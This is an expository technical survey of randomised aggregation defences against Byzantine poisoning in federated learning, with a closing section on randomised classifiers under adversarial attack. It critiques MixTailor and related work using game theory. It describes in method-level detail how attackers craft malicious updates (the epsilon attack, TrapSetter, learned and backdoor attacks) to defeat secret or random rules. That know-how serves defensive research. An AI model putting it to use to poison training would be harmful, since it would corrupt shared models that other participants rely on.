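| Known fixed rule | Uses the same rule every round | Takes the version tailored to that rule |
| Known pool | Draws one of the four each round | Takes the most damaging of the four versions |
| Secret pool, uniform | Draws each of the four with equal probability | Not stated |
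| Secret pool, weighted | Favours rules whose output agrees with trusted data | Not stated |

For each server, the researchers measured how far accuracy fell below that of plain averaging without an attack. This drop includes any accuracy a robust rule loses even without an attack, so it does not isolate the attacker's damage.

They present the results as graphs, and the text describes only how the servers ranked. Against the tailored attacks, the secret pool with weighted draws lost the least accuracy and the secret pool with uniform draws came second. Both did better than the known pool and the known fixed rules on both datasets. The advantage remained when the researchers raised the number of workers to 500 and 1,000, with a tenth of them malicious, and when they varied how similar the workers' data were on CIFAR-10.

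Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to random draws interrupting the attack. An attack tailored to one rule does its full damage only in rounds when the server draws that rule, and honest updates can repair some of the damage in between. Because the server also samples the workers, some rounds include few or no malicious ones, which interrupts the attack further. Both effects are plausible, but neither depends on secrecy, since a server that published its pool of rules would still draw rules and sample workers in the same way.

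Zhao and colleagues also tried three attacks that do not depend on the rule: random noise, training on wrong labels, and A Little Is Enough. All the defences, fixed or random, performed about equally well, and their losses did not grow with the share of malicious workers. This supports the case for secrecy if an attacker who does not know the rule has to fall back on attacks like these. In that case, however, the server could use any one of the four rules and would not need to choose among them at random. They did not run their tailored attacks against a fixed secret rule, so their claim that secrecy protects such a rule rests only on argument.

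### How the attacker chose its attack

The comparison between the known pool and the secret pool with uniform draws should measure the value of secrecy. Both servers held the same four rules. If the known-pool server also drew each rule with equal probability, which the paper does not specify, the two servers were identical, and any difference in accuracy came from the attacker's choice of attack or from chance variation between runs.

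Against the known pool, the attacker used whichever of the four tailored versions did the most damage. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how it chose a version to use against the secret pool. It may have picked one at random, kept to one throughout, or changed between rounds. If it had chosen the version that most damaged the known pool, the two results would have been the same except for chance. The measured advantage of secrecy is therefore the difference in damage between the best attack and one chosen by an unspecified method. If that method was poor, secrecy would look valuable whatever rules the pool contained.

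The researchers also do not describe an attacker who learned from the results of earlier rounds. They warn that repeated trials could identify a fixed rule, and they draw rules at random to prevent this. But the draws hide only which rule is in use in each round. An attacker could still find out which attack works best on average by trying each of the four versions for a number of rounds and keeping the one that lowered accuracy most, without knowing which rules were in the pool. Related feedback attacks already existed when the experiments took place. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) had designed one for an unknown rule, in which the attacker adjusts its malicious model according to the aggregated model that the server releases.

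Zhao and colleagues describe the secret pool with uniform draws as the worst case for a black-box server, since a server with more information could only do better. This is the worst case only for what the server knows, and if an attacker guesses well or learns quickly, the result for the known pool is a safer estimate. Reporting the damage from each of the four versions separately would be more informative. If the damage differed little between versions, the pool would hardly be worth hiding, while a large difference would show how much an attacker would lose by guessing wrongly.

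### Weighted draws and trusted data

The secret pool with weighted draws gave the best results, but besides secrecy, its server had the advantage of a small set of trusted data, called a root dataset. In each round the server trains the current model briefly on these data to get its own update. It then applies all four rules to the workers' updates and compares each result with its own update. The more similar a result is, the more likely the server is to use it.

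If an attack reverses Krum in some round, Krum's output will probably disagree with the trusted update, and the server will seldom choose it. This protects the model even when the attacker knows all four rules. The pool was secret for both uniform and weighted draws, so the improvement from one to the other is due to the trusted data. Comparing weighted draws from a secret pool with uniform draws from a known one mixes the effect of secrecy with that of the trusted data. Separating them would also require testing weighted draws from a known pool, which the experiments did not include.

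Other work suggests that trusted data can protect training well without secrecy. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a server that also applies several rules in each round. The server tests each resulting model on 100 trusted examples and keeps the one with the lowest error. The selection is not random, and they do not claim that the rules are hidden. In tests with 30 workers on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by an average of well under 10 points across a range of attacks, even when 30 to 50 percent of the workers were malicious.

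Yue and colleagues then designed an attack for such servers. The attacker first estimates the model that honest training would produce next. It then searches nearby for a model that performs badly on the attacker's own data, and sends updates meant to pull the server towards that model. When at least 30 percent of the workers were malicious, this attack lowered accuracy by up to 15 points more than the other attacks did. The attacker never runs the server's rules while preparing its updates, so keeping those rules secret would probably not have stopped the attack.

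## The case for a public pool and a secret draw

A server that hides its pool of rules must keep it secret throughout training, whereas each draw needs to stay secret for only one round. In 2022, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues designed MixTailor with a public pool and a secret draw, assuming an attacker who knows everything except the server's random seed. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues argued for hiding the pool as well.

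A result from learning theory shows that randomness can be essential to a defence. *Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* considers an attacker who corrupts a small share of the training examples to cause an error on one chosen test case. This attacker can make any deterministic method fail almost every time, and only randomised methods reach the lowest possible error. The result does not carry over to aggregation rules, because an attacker who wants to ruin a whole model has a different aim.

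### One round of MixTailor

The Byzantine workers agree on what to send after seeing the honest gradients. Once all the updates have arrived, the server draws one of its M rules, each with probability 1/M, and applies only that rule.

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues vary the aggregation rule itself because varying only a parameter, as random subsampling does, leaves a fixed structure that the attacker can imitate and attack. They draw the rule uniformly at random, which is simple but may not be the best choice. Xie, Pethick and colleagues later studied the contest between server and attacker as a game in *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning* (2024).

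MixTailor defines resilience by two conditions on the server's output. First, the output's inner product with the true gradient must be positive on average, over both the workers' random data and the server's draw. Because this condition applies only to the average, a single round may still move the model in the wrong direction. Second, the average second, third and fourth powers of the output's length must stay within limits, so that very large outputs are rare.

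### How many rules an attack can break

Suppose an attack reverses q of the M rules, so that their average output points against the true gradient. Call the inner product of a rule's average output with the true gradient its progress. Three more quantities are needed:

- β is the smallest progress that any surviving rule makes.
- λ is the greatest length that the average output of a broken rule can have.
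- L is the greatest length that the true gradient can have anywhere in the space of possible models.

The inner product of two vectors is never lower than minus the product of their lengths, so the progress of a broken rule is at worst −λL. The server draws a surviving rule with probability (M − q)/M and a broken one with probability q/M, which gives:

average progress ≥ (M − q)/M × β − q/M × λL

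The right-hand side is positive when (M − q)β is greater than qλL. Dividing both by qβ and rearranging gives MixTailor's condition:

M/q > 1 + λL/β

If the worst broken rule does as much harm as the weakest surviving rule does good, λL/β is 1 and the condition holds as long as the attack breaks fewer than half of the rules. If the harm is nine times the good, the limit falls to a tenth of the rules. The condition of Zhao and colleagues also covers rules with unequal probabilities. When every rule is equally likely, it takes the same form as the one here, with the actual harm r in place of the upper limit λL.

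In the worked example with honest updates of −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, an attacker who sent −1.5 could reverse the direction of the average output of a coin toss between Krum and the trimmed mean. If the server adds the median and the geometric median to the pool, Krum still returns −1, but the trimmed mean returns 0.33 and the two new rules each return 0.5. The average output is then 0.08, which points in the right direction. The attacker cannot push it any lower, because each of the four rules is already at its minimum.

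MixTailor's condition is narrowly not met in this case. With the values from this one round, λ and L are both 1 and β is 1/3, so M/q must exceed 4, but it is exactly 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it treats every surviving rule as if it were the weakest.

The four-rule pool still makes much less progress than the median alone, which never returns less than 0.5 here. Adding a rule with no robustness, such as plain averaging, would be far worse. With averaging as a fifth rule, a Byzantine worker that sent −100 would drag the pool's average output down to −3.5. Adding more rules can't make up for the effect of averaging, because λ has no upper limit while averaging is in the pool.

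### The pool of 64 rules

The pool in the MixTailor experiments contains 64 rules in four classes of 16: Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Bulyan. Within a class, the rules measure distance with different ℓp norms. An ℓp norm raises the difference in every parameter to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Ordinary distance has p = 2, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest single difference. The researchers drew p at random between 1 and 16 for each rule. They also varied which rule Bulyan uses in its two stages.

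Sixty-four equally likely rules make a key of six bits. But rules in the same class work in much the same way, and an attack on one may well break the others. If an attack breaks whole classes at a time, the key has only two bits and the condition looks like this:

| Classes broken | q | M/q | λL/β must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Two | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Three | 48 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

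With one class broken, the defence can tolerate harm from the worst broken rule of up to three times the benefit from the weakest unbroken rule. Raising the number of rules per class from 16 to 1,000 would not change the table, because only the fraction of broken rules matters. The classes are not fully separate, since some versions of Bulyan use Krum in one of their stages. If an attack on Krum also broke a quarter of the Bulyan class, q would be 20 and λL/β would have to stay below 2.2.

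The server cannot check these limits in advance, just as it cannot check the condition of Zhao and colleagues. As the model approaches a minimum of the error, the true gradient shrinks to zero and every rule's progress shrinks with it, so β approaches zero. L stays fixed because it is the greatest length of the gradient anywhere. The ratio λL/β therefore grows without limit, and towards the end of training no pool satisfies the condition on it. According to *Fall of Empires*, the ε attack works best at this same stage.

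Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove a separate result for Krum with an arbitrary ℓp norm. Let σ² bound the variance of the honest updates and let d be the number of parameters. If all workers draw on the same data, the squared distance between the rule's average output and the true gradient is at most:

2σ² × (1 + d^(|p − 2|/p) × (1 + 2f/(n − 2f − 2)))

With 12 workers, two of them Byzantine, and p = 2, this upper bound is about 5.3σ². For a model with a million parameters and p = 16, it is about 600,000σ². The real error may be far smaller, but the Krum class gets its variety by including many members for which the bound guarantees almost nothing. They also prove that training with this form of Krum converges under further assumptions, including that the gradient stays large enough when the parameters are large.

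### Can one attack break several classes?

The case for a mixed pool is that its rules have different weaknesses. Yue and colleagues found in their tests that every existing defence fails against some attack, so a server has reason to combine several. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues argue that a small ε breaks Krum and a large one breaks the median, so no single attack breaks both.

They support this with two published bounds. An attack on Krum must be small, of order 1/√d, while an attack on the median must be at least of order |1 − r|. Here r is the spread of the honest updates divided by the product of √(n − f − 1) and the largest entry in their mean. They conclude that the two ranges do not overlap if r is at least 1 − 1/√d. This does not follow, because r = 1 meets their condition but makes the lower limit for the median zero, which excludes none of the small attacks that break Krum.

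The experiments do not show a clean separation either. In *Fall of Empires*, ε = 0.1 defeated both rules when nearly half of the workers were Byzantine. In MixTailor's own CIFAR-10 tests, where only a sixth were Byzantine, ε = 0.1 corrupted Krum early in training, and the median failed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. The attack may not fully explain the median's failures, since the researchers found that the median could fail to converge at a higher learning rate even without Byzantine workers. But if one attack does break both classes, M/q falls to 2.

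### Attacks with a fixed ε

The main experiments used 12 workers, of whom two were Byzantine and could see all the honest gradients. The workers trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. The Byzantine workers used the ε attack in every round, with ε = 0.1 or ε = 10. Yue and colleagues give a formula showing that this attack reverses a plain average when ε exceeds the number of honest workers divided by the number of Byzantine ones, which is 5 here. The larger attack would have reversed training on an undefended server, while the smaller one would have slowed it by about a fifth.

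The researchers compared MixTailor with Krum, with the median, and with an ideal server that knows which workers are honest and averages only their updates. On MNIST, MixTailor came within one percentage point of the ideal server under both attacks, and its accuracy fluctuated much less during training than Krum's or the median's. The attack with ε = 0.2 defeated Krum but not MixTailor, because MixTailor's pool also contained rules that withstand this attack, such as the median and the geometric median.

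MixTailor also held up when each honest worker had examples of only one digit. For every rule compared in that test, the server first resampled the updates to make them more alike. All the rules withstood the "A Little Is Enough" attack with momentum switched off, so that test does not distinguish between them.

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues state that, under a given attack, MixTailor always did better than the worst rule in the pool but always did worse than some other rule in it. Any average over a pool behaves this way, as the worked example suggests. MixTailor is useful to a server that doesn't know which rule will work best. If the same rule did well under every attack, the server could use that rule alone.

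Removing the Bulyan class from the pool raised accuracy by about two points under both attacks, while removing the geometric median lowered it. The researchers expected the second result, because the attacks were designed for Krum and the median. It also means that some of MixTailor's success came from a class of rules that the attacks did not target. An attacker who knew the pool would have had good reason to look for an attack on the geometric median too.

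When the number of Byzantine workers doubled to four, the geometric median showed such a weakness at ε = 10. The server also had to drop Bulyan, which needs at least 19 workers to tolerate four Byzantine ones, leaving 48 rules in three classes. With one class broken, M/q is 3 instead of 4, so the pool offered less protection as the attack grew stronger. MixTailor still did better than the worst rule.

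### The adaptive attack

The fixed attacks make no use of what the attacker knows about the pool. For a harder test, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues let the attacker choose ε afresh in each round from four values: 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. Against Krum or the median, the attacker ran the server's rule with each value and sent the one that gave the smallest inner product with the honest gradient. On MNIST, with two Byzantine workers in 12, the accuracies were:

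| Server | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of honest updates only | 97.62–97.68% |
| MixTailor | 91.80–92.55% |
| Median | 85–87% |
| Krum | 83–85% |

MixTailor lost five to six points compared with the ideal server, about half as much as the median lost. These are the strongest results in its favour, but the attacker did not face the three defences on equal terms.

Against Krum and the median, the attacker optimised ε for the rule the server was about to use. Against MixTailor, it picked one of the 64 rules at random in each round and optimised ε for that rule. Its pick had a one in 64 chance of matching the server's draw and a one in four chance of being in the same class. The researchers chose this design so that the attack would need a similar amount of computation against each defence.

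An attacker who knows the pool could instead send the ε that does the most damage on average, as in the analysis by Zhao and colleagues. This attack tests MixTailor's definition of resilience most directly, because that definition concerns average progress over the pool. The published experiment did not include this attack.

Changing ε from round to round may have weakened the attack further. In a separate test, the researchers let the attacker choose at random between a small ε meant for Krum and a large one meant for the median. This worked less well than an attack tailored to either rule, and they concluded that an attack must be applied consistently over consecutive rounds to be effective. An attacker who optimises against a different random rule each time will also tend to switch between values of ε.

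Even so, MixTailor lost at least five points on MNIST against this poorly aimed attacker, compared with at most one against the fixed attacks. The difference may come from the ε values 0.5 and 1, which the fixed attacks did not use. Running each of the four values throughout training and reporting the worst result would have been informative. An attacker who chose the best ε for the pool as a whole could do at least as much damage in any single round, and probably more over all of training. The extra damage is unknown, but it could be enough to cancel MixTailor's lead of roughly five points over the median.

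The range of attacks was also narrow. The attacker could not choose a value between ε = 1 and ε = 10, and both Byzantine workers always sent the same vector. Yue and colleagues point out that attackers can split into groups that use different methods in the same round. Against a public pool, one worker could send an update designed for Krum while another sent one designed for the median.

The comparison also left out two of the pool's four classes, with no results for the geometric median or Bulyan used alone under the adaptive attack. Under every other attack, at least one fixed rule beat MixTailor, so one of these two may have beaten it here too.

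Researchers who randomise among image classifiers have been more careful about this. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) adds classifiers one at a time, training each on examples that fool the existing mixture. Producing these examples requires an attack on the whole mixture, because an attack on a single randomly chosen member would not be enough.

### The cost of attacking the whole pool

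Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues argue that such an attack takes a lot of computation when the pool is large. Let Tᵢ be the number of operations an attacker needs to design a tailored attack on rule i. They claim that an attack on MixTailor needs at least on the order of T₁ + T₂ + … + T_M operations, because an attacker who did less work would fail to break at least one rule.

But the attacker can make the average progress negative without breaking every rule, if it breaks some of them badly enough, as with the coin toss between Krum and the trimmed mean. A single update can also break several rules at once, in which case the attacker does not need a separate attack for each. The researchers themselves say that versions of a rule with the same structure are equally hard to attack, so the attacker might need to study only one rule from each class.

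If the attacker did have to run every rule, the computing time would still grow only in proportion to the size of the pool. In the researchers' timings, applying a rule from the pool took about 5 milliseconds on average. The table below uses that figure to estimate how long an attacker would need to test four values of ε in each of the 50,000 rounds of an MNIST run, on one graphics processor of the kind they used.

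| Rules tested per round | Rule evaluations per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One, as in the published attack | 4 | 17 minutes |
| One from each class | 16 | 66 minutes |
| All 64 | 256 | 18 hours |

The evaluations are independent, so an attacker with several processors could run them in parallel. Larger models would slow the attacker down, but they would slow the server down too. A defence that multiplies the attacker's work by 64 is a nuisance, but it lacks the security of a cryptographic key, which multiplies the work beyond what any computer can do.

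A stronger argument is that the best attack is hard to find. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues state that it is NP-hard in general to choose Byzantine updates that reverse all M rules at once and differ enough from each other to pass a filter for duplicates. This means that no known method solves every case efficiently. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) proves a similar result for attacks on a system that chooses at random among classifiers, if the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data. It also finds that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be completely ineffective, and that the attacker may have to randomise as well.

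These results give a server only limited protection, because an attacker may be able to find a good enough attack even when the best one is hard to find. A pool with four classes is also small and fixed. If all the Byzantine workers send the same multiple of the honest average, the attacker has only one number to choose. The problem is still nonconvex, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck, but the attacker can easily try a few hundred values of a single number.

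Averages are also more useful for attacking training than for attacking a randomised classifier. Such a classifier uses one of its members for each query, and the average of the members may resemble none of them. Training adds up the steps from successive rounds, so when the steps are small, their average largely determines the model's path.

### The price for the server

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues describe MixTailor's robustness as a "free lunch" because it adds no communication and, they say, no computation compared with deterministic rules. The server runs only one rule per round, so its average cost is the average cost of the rules in the pool, and its worst round costs as much as the slowest rule. They measured the time per aggregation step with 12 workers:

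| Rule | Microseconds per step |
|---|---|
| Average of honest updates only | 60 |
| Median | 153 |
| Krum | 2,176 |
| MixTailor | 4,980 |
| Bulyan | 6,700 |

MixTailor was faster than Bulyan but took more than twice as long as Krum and about 33 times as long as the median. These figures are rough because the researchers timed only ten steps, in which MixTailor can have drawn at most ten of its 64 rules. Switching to MixTailor would slow down a server that runs the median, but not one that runs Bulyan.

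The extra aggregation time is small in absolute terms for a model of this size. Over 50,000 steps, MixTailor would spend about four minutes on aggregation, compared with eight seconds for the median. In a federation of phones, waiting for the workers would usually take far longer. Aggregation time matters more when there are many workers, because the computation in Krum and Bulyan grows with the square of the number of workers, while the computation in the two medians grows linearly.

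A server could probably save time and gain accuracy by leaving out Bulyan, which was the slowest rule the researchers timed and whose removal raised accuracy by two points in these experiments. The pool would then have three classes instead of four, so the guarantee would set a tighter limit on λL/β.

### Attacks that need only one round

MixTailor depends on training in many small steps, because good draws can then repair the damage from bad ones. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues therefore limit their claims to training in which no single round can change the accuracy much. They leave attacks that succeed in one round to future work and exclude backdoors.

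If an attacker needs just one successful round, a secret draw only delays it. Suppose the attacker prepares for one of the four classes in every round and succeeds whenever the server draws from that class. The chance that it has not succeeded after 20 rounds is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. More classes would lengthen the wait, but even with 20 equally likely classes, the attacker would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding within 100 rounds.

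This limit matters more in federated learning than in the MixTailor experiments, where each worker sent a single gradient per round. In the setting Yue and colleagues describe, a worker takes several training steps on its own data before reporting the total change. Each round therefore moves the model further, and the server has more damage to repair if it draws a badly broken rule.

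## What can a random choice guarantee against an attacker who knows the pool?

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues draw uniformly from a pool of rules, which rarely gives the best protection the pool allows. A defender can use game theory to calculate better probabilities and to identify when no random draw can help.

### One round as a game

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains. A round of training is such a game if the server picks a rule, the attacker picks an attack without seeing which rule was picked, and a table gives the damage for each combination. The attacker may know the whole table. In the following invented example, the server can use Krum or the median, the attacker has two attacks, and the entries are points of accuracy lost.

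| Attack | Loss with Krum | Loss with the median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 30 |

A server that always uses the same rule plays a pure strategy. If the attacker knows that the rule is Krum, it sends A and the server loses 40. If it knows that the rule is the median, it sends B and the server loses 30. The server therefore loses at least 30 whenever it uses a fixed rule that the attacker knows.

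A server that draws its rule with set probabilities plays a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability of drawing Krum. The average losses are:

attack A: 40p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 30p

attack B: 5p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 25p

The first loss rises with p and the second falls, so the server minimises the larger loss by making them equal. At p = 4/11, both attacks cause a loss of about 20.9 points, and an attacker who knows both rules and their probabilities can do no better. With a uniform draw, attack A causes a loss of 25 points and attack B a loss of 17.5, so the worst-case loss is 25.

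The attacker can also choose at random. If it sends A with probability 5/11, the server loses 20.9 on average whichever rule it uses. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The average loss of 20.9 is called the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with a finite number of choices has such a value.

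The cap of 20.9 holds only on average, since the server still loses 40 whenever it draws Krum against attack A. The cap also depends on keeping the draw secret until the attacker has chosen its attack. An attacker who foresaw every draw would use A against Krum and B against the median, for an average loss of 33.6, which is worse than the 30 the server would lose by always using the median. If the attacker foresees only some of the draws, the mixture remains the better choice as long as the attacker foresees fewer than five in seven.

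### When mixing gains nothing

If the attacker also has a third attack, C, that causes a loss of 25 points against either rule, the best cap rises to 25, because no choice of probabilities can reduce that loss. The server reaches this cap by drawing Krum with any probability between 20 and 50 percent, so a uniform draw is now optimal. If C instead causes a loss of 30 points against both rules, the best cap is 30, which the server could also reach by using the median alone.

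A random draw therefore helps only if the rules are vulnerable to different attacks. It beats the best fixed rule unless some attack, or random mixture of attacks, does at least as much harm to every rule in the pool as the best fixed rule suffers in its own worst case. In the earlier example with five workers, an update of −1.5 did the most possible harm to both Krum and the trimmed mean, so the server's best strategy was to use the trimmed mean every time. How often real attacks work against several rules has to be measured.

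Calculated probabilities also protect the server when its pool includes a bad rule. Suppose the server adds plain averaging to Krum and the median, and averaging loses 60 points under both A and B. The best strategy never picks averaging, so the cap on the average loss stays at 20.9 points. A uniform draw from the three rules would lose 36.7 points on average to attack A, more than the median alone loses to either attack.

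A large pool may also be unnecessary. In such a game, the server never needs to use more rules than the attacker has attacks. The attacker in MixTailor's adaptive test could choose among four values of ε, so in any one round a well-chosen mixture of at most four of the 64 rules would have given the best possible cap against it.

Some games need no random choice at all. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), the attacker decides how heavily to poison its updates, on a scale ρ from 0 to 1, and the server decides how severely to penalise poisoning, with a strength λ. A malicious worker's influence is roughly its weight in the aggregate multiplied by ρ, and the penalty lowers the weight as ρ rises. Apart from a constant factor, the attacker maximises:

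(R + θ)ρ − λρ²

Here R and θ come from the formula for the worker's weight. The attacker's payoff is highest at ρ = (R + θ)/(2λ), or at 1 if that is smaller. With R + θ = 1, a penalty of λ = 2 lowers the attacker's best choice to ρ = 0.25. The server's best strategy is the strongest penalty available, which it can announce. This gives an equilibrium of a simplified version of the game. The equilibrium is possible because the attacker's payoff changes smoothly with ρ and has a single peak, whereas the choice between Krum and the median is all or nothing.

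### Setting the probabilities by simulation

A real server has to estimate the table of losses. It can do this by taking a list of attacks and simulating each one against each rule, using stand-ins for the honest updates.

Fictitious play is a simple way to calculate the probabilities from the table. The server and an imaginary attacker play the game repeatedly, each time choosing what would have done best against everything the other has played so far. In the invented game with attacks A and B, if the server begins with the median, it picks the median seven times and Krum four times in the first 11 plays, which happens to match the best mixture. In later plays, Krum's share moves away from 4/11 and back by ever smaller amounts.

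*Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning* describes RobustTailor, a defence that uses simulation to set the probability of choosing each aggregation rule. The attacker may know enough to tailor its attack to the defence, but it can't know which rule the server will choose, because the choice is random. The paper proves that training converges under this defence. In its experiments, RobustTailor performed almost as well as an ideal server that knows which workers are honest.

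The simulation reduces privacy somewhat, presumably because the server needs something that resembles the workers' data. In one version of their summary, Xie and colleagues claim "almost the same privacy guarantees" as standard robust rules, and in another they acknowledge "a minor trade-off of privacy". The two descriptions are compatible, but the second is a clearer warning to a hospital or bank that joined because its data would stay private.

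With a uniform draw, MixTailor came within one point of an ideal server on MNIST when the attacker used a fixed ε. A similar result with calculated probabilities therefore does not show how much those probabilities contribute. A more informative test would compare them with equal probabilities over the same pool, against an attacker who chooses the best attack on each mixture.

The guarantee from any simulated game also depends on how accurate and complete the table is. If every entry is within 3 points of the truth, the real cap is at most 3 points higher than the calculated one. A missing row is more serious, because the server may have chosen its probabilities without considering the most damaging attack. If the server in the example had left out attack C, it would have calculated a cap of 20.9 points but could lose 30. The worst-case bounds of the individual rules would still hold, because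 they do not depend on the game.

### Choosing a rule on evidence

The server can choose a rule after seeing the updates, which may reveal what kind of attack is under way. In the game with attacks A and B, a server that always recognised the attack would use the median against A and Krum against B. The attacker's best option would then be A, and the server would lose only 10 points, about half of what it loses with the best random draw. The server could publish its method of choosing, because the choice depends on what the attacker does.

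If such a server misjudges the attack in a share e of the rounds, attack A does average damage of 10 + 30e, which stays below 20.9 as long as e is below 4/11. The attacker would naturally respond by sending updates that mislead the server about which rule is best.

The hybrid defences of Yue and colleagues base their choice on evidence. Hybrid-R, described earlier, keeps whichever result does best on trusted examples. Hybrid-NR needs no trusted data. The server applies several rules to the updates, then passes the results to a final rule as a smaller set of updates. The final rule was FreqFed, which converts each update into frequencies, discards the high ones, groups the updates by how similar their remaining frequencies are, and averages the largest group.

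Yue and colleagues also tested attackers who varied their methods. FreqFed on its own withstood the ε attack and a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin when each was used separately, but it failed when half of the attackers used one and half used the other in the same round, because the mixture of malicious updates disrupted its grouping step. Both hybrids withstood this combination, as well as attackers who switched methods between rounds. But combining attacks does not always help the attacker. Balance, a rule that accepts only updates close to one computed from trusted data, suffered more from Neurotoxin alone than from Neurotoxin combined with another attack.

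The hybrids are slower because the server runs every rule. On CIFAR-10, Krum took 0.30 seconds, Hybrid-R 1.33 and Hybrid-NR 1.57. The server could run the rules in parallel to save time.

TrapSetter, the attack described earlier that Yue and colleagues designed for such servers, pulls the server towards a bad model close to the one that honest updates would produce next. To find this trap, the attacker searches a grid of points along two directions, that of the honest update and a random one. It then sends updates that would move the model to the worst of these points if the server used plain averaging. The server does not randomise, but each malicious worker draws its own radius and scale at random.

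Yue and colleagues explain that their hybrids are good at rejecting updates that are too long, point backwards or contain added noise. A trap need not have any of these features. TrapSetter therefore resembles attack C, because the server may see the malicious updates and still have no rule that handles them well. The ε attack can do more damage than TrapSetter to Krum or the trimmed mean when the server uses one of them alone. Combining rules protects the server from the worst attack on each rule, but an attacker may still find a new attack on the combination.

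When 40 percent of the workers were malicious, a larger trusted set generally reduced the damage to Hybrid-R under all the attacks. With only 100 trusted examples, reusing them every round may bias the server towards results that suit those examples. Yue and colleagues suspect this is why Hybrid-R could do worse than Hybrid-NR under one attack on CIFAR-10.

Instead of choosing among rules, a server can also use evidence about the workers to weight their updates. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such defence, AdaAggRL. For each update, the server searches for a small set of artificial images that would have produced a similar update. An honest worker trains on the same data throughout, so its reconstructed images should look alike from round to round, while a malicious worker's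 tend to vary erratically.

The server gives each worker four scores, based on how its current images compare with its earlier ones and with the average over all workers, and on how well the reconstruction worked. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) decides how much each score counts and sets the threshold for excluding a worker. Workers that repeatedly fall below the threshold lose influence in later rounds. Parsa and colleagues also learn the workers' weights, but as part of the same optimisation problem that trains the model.

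Wang and colleagues tested their defence with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks. In the learned attack, the attacker simulates training from the models it receives and uses reinforcement learning to find harmful updates. FLTrust is a rule that relies on trusted data.

| Rule | ε attack | Attack of Fang and colleagues | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
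| Krum | 70% | 73% | 9% |
| Median | 73% | 10% | 9% |
| FLTrust | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AdaAggRL | 75% | 76% | 75% |

The learned attack reduced accuracy to chance under both Krum and the median, so it would probably have defeated a random draw between the two as well. AdaAggRL lost almost no accuracy under the same attack. But Wang and colleagues left attacks designed for AdaAggRL to future work. They suggest that such an attacker could look for the most harmful update that keeps its reconstructed data stable. Their results are weak evidence of how well AdaAggRL would withstand that attack.

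The defence also reportedly tolerates up to 90 percent malicious workers under two of the attacks tested. No method without trusted data can guarantee such tolerance in general, because a malicious majority could behave exactly like honest workers with different data.

A round of AdaAggRL on CIFAR-10 took 7.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for Krum and 3.5 for the median. Its effect on privacy is harder to accept than its running time, because the server tries to reconstruct the data that federated learning is supposed to keep from it. Wang and colleagues do need only rough images, however, and stop the search after 30 steps.

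### Randomised classifiers under attack

Researchers have also studied random choice in classifiers that are already trained, where the attacker alters an input to cause a mistake. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, treats this as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter the inputs. They assume that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, for example because it risks detection, and prove that the game then has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The best attack against any classifier makes some other classifier preferable, and that other classifier has a different best attack.

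They also prove that a random mixture can improve on any deterministic classifier. The defender finds the best attack on the original classifier and adds a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. In their illustration, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Retraining it to resist the attack protects five of these but exposes four others, so the attacker can now fool it on seven. Using the original and the second classifier half the time each leaves two points where the attacker can always succeed and nine where it can succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5.

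In the experiments, the second classifier handled a fifth of the queries. The attacker knew both classifiers and their probabilities and optimised its attack against the exact average. On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 55 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 42 percent for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. Without an attack, the mixture was 3 percentage points less accurate than the single classifier.

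Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides choose at random. Von Neumann's theorem does not settle this, because the players have infinitely many choices. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proved that approximate equilibria always exist, so the defender can guarantee an average loss arbitrarily close to the most that the attacker can force. The paper also presented the first algorithms for learning a mixture that approaches this value.

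The theory has held up better than the experiments. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) introduced ARC, an attack designed for random mixtures, which broke the defence of Pinot and colleagues. Tests with earlier adaptive attacks had made such mixtures look more robust than they were. The measured gain of 13 points is therefore no longer good evidence for randomisation. The attacker in that test knew everything except the draw, but its search method was inadequate.

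Other random defences failed when attackers aimed at their average behaviour. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that transformed each input at random before classifying it. It withstood the best attacks of its time until attackers applied the same transformations while designing their inputs. An attacker can draw many random transformations, calculate how a small change to the input affects the average error, and repeat.

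Lucas and colleagues also point out that a random classifier is weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the classifier labels an altered input correctly with probability p, the chance that it does so N times in a row is:

p^N

If each try fails with probability p = 0.99, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Repeating a query doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, because it gives the same answer every time.

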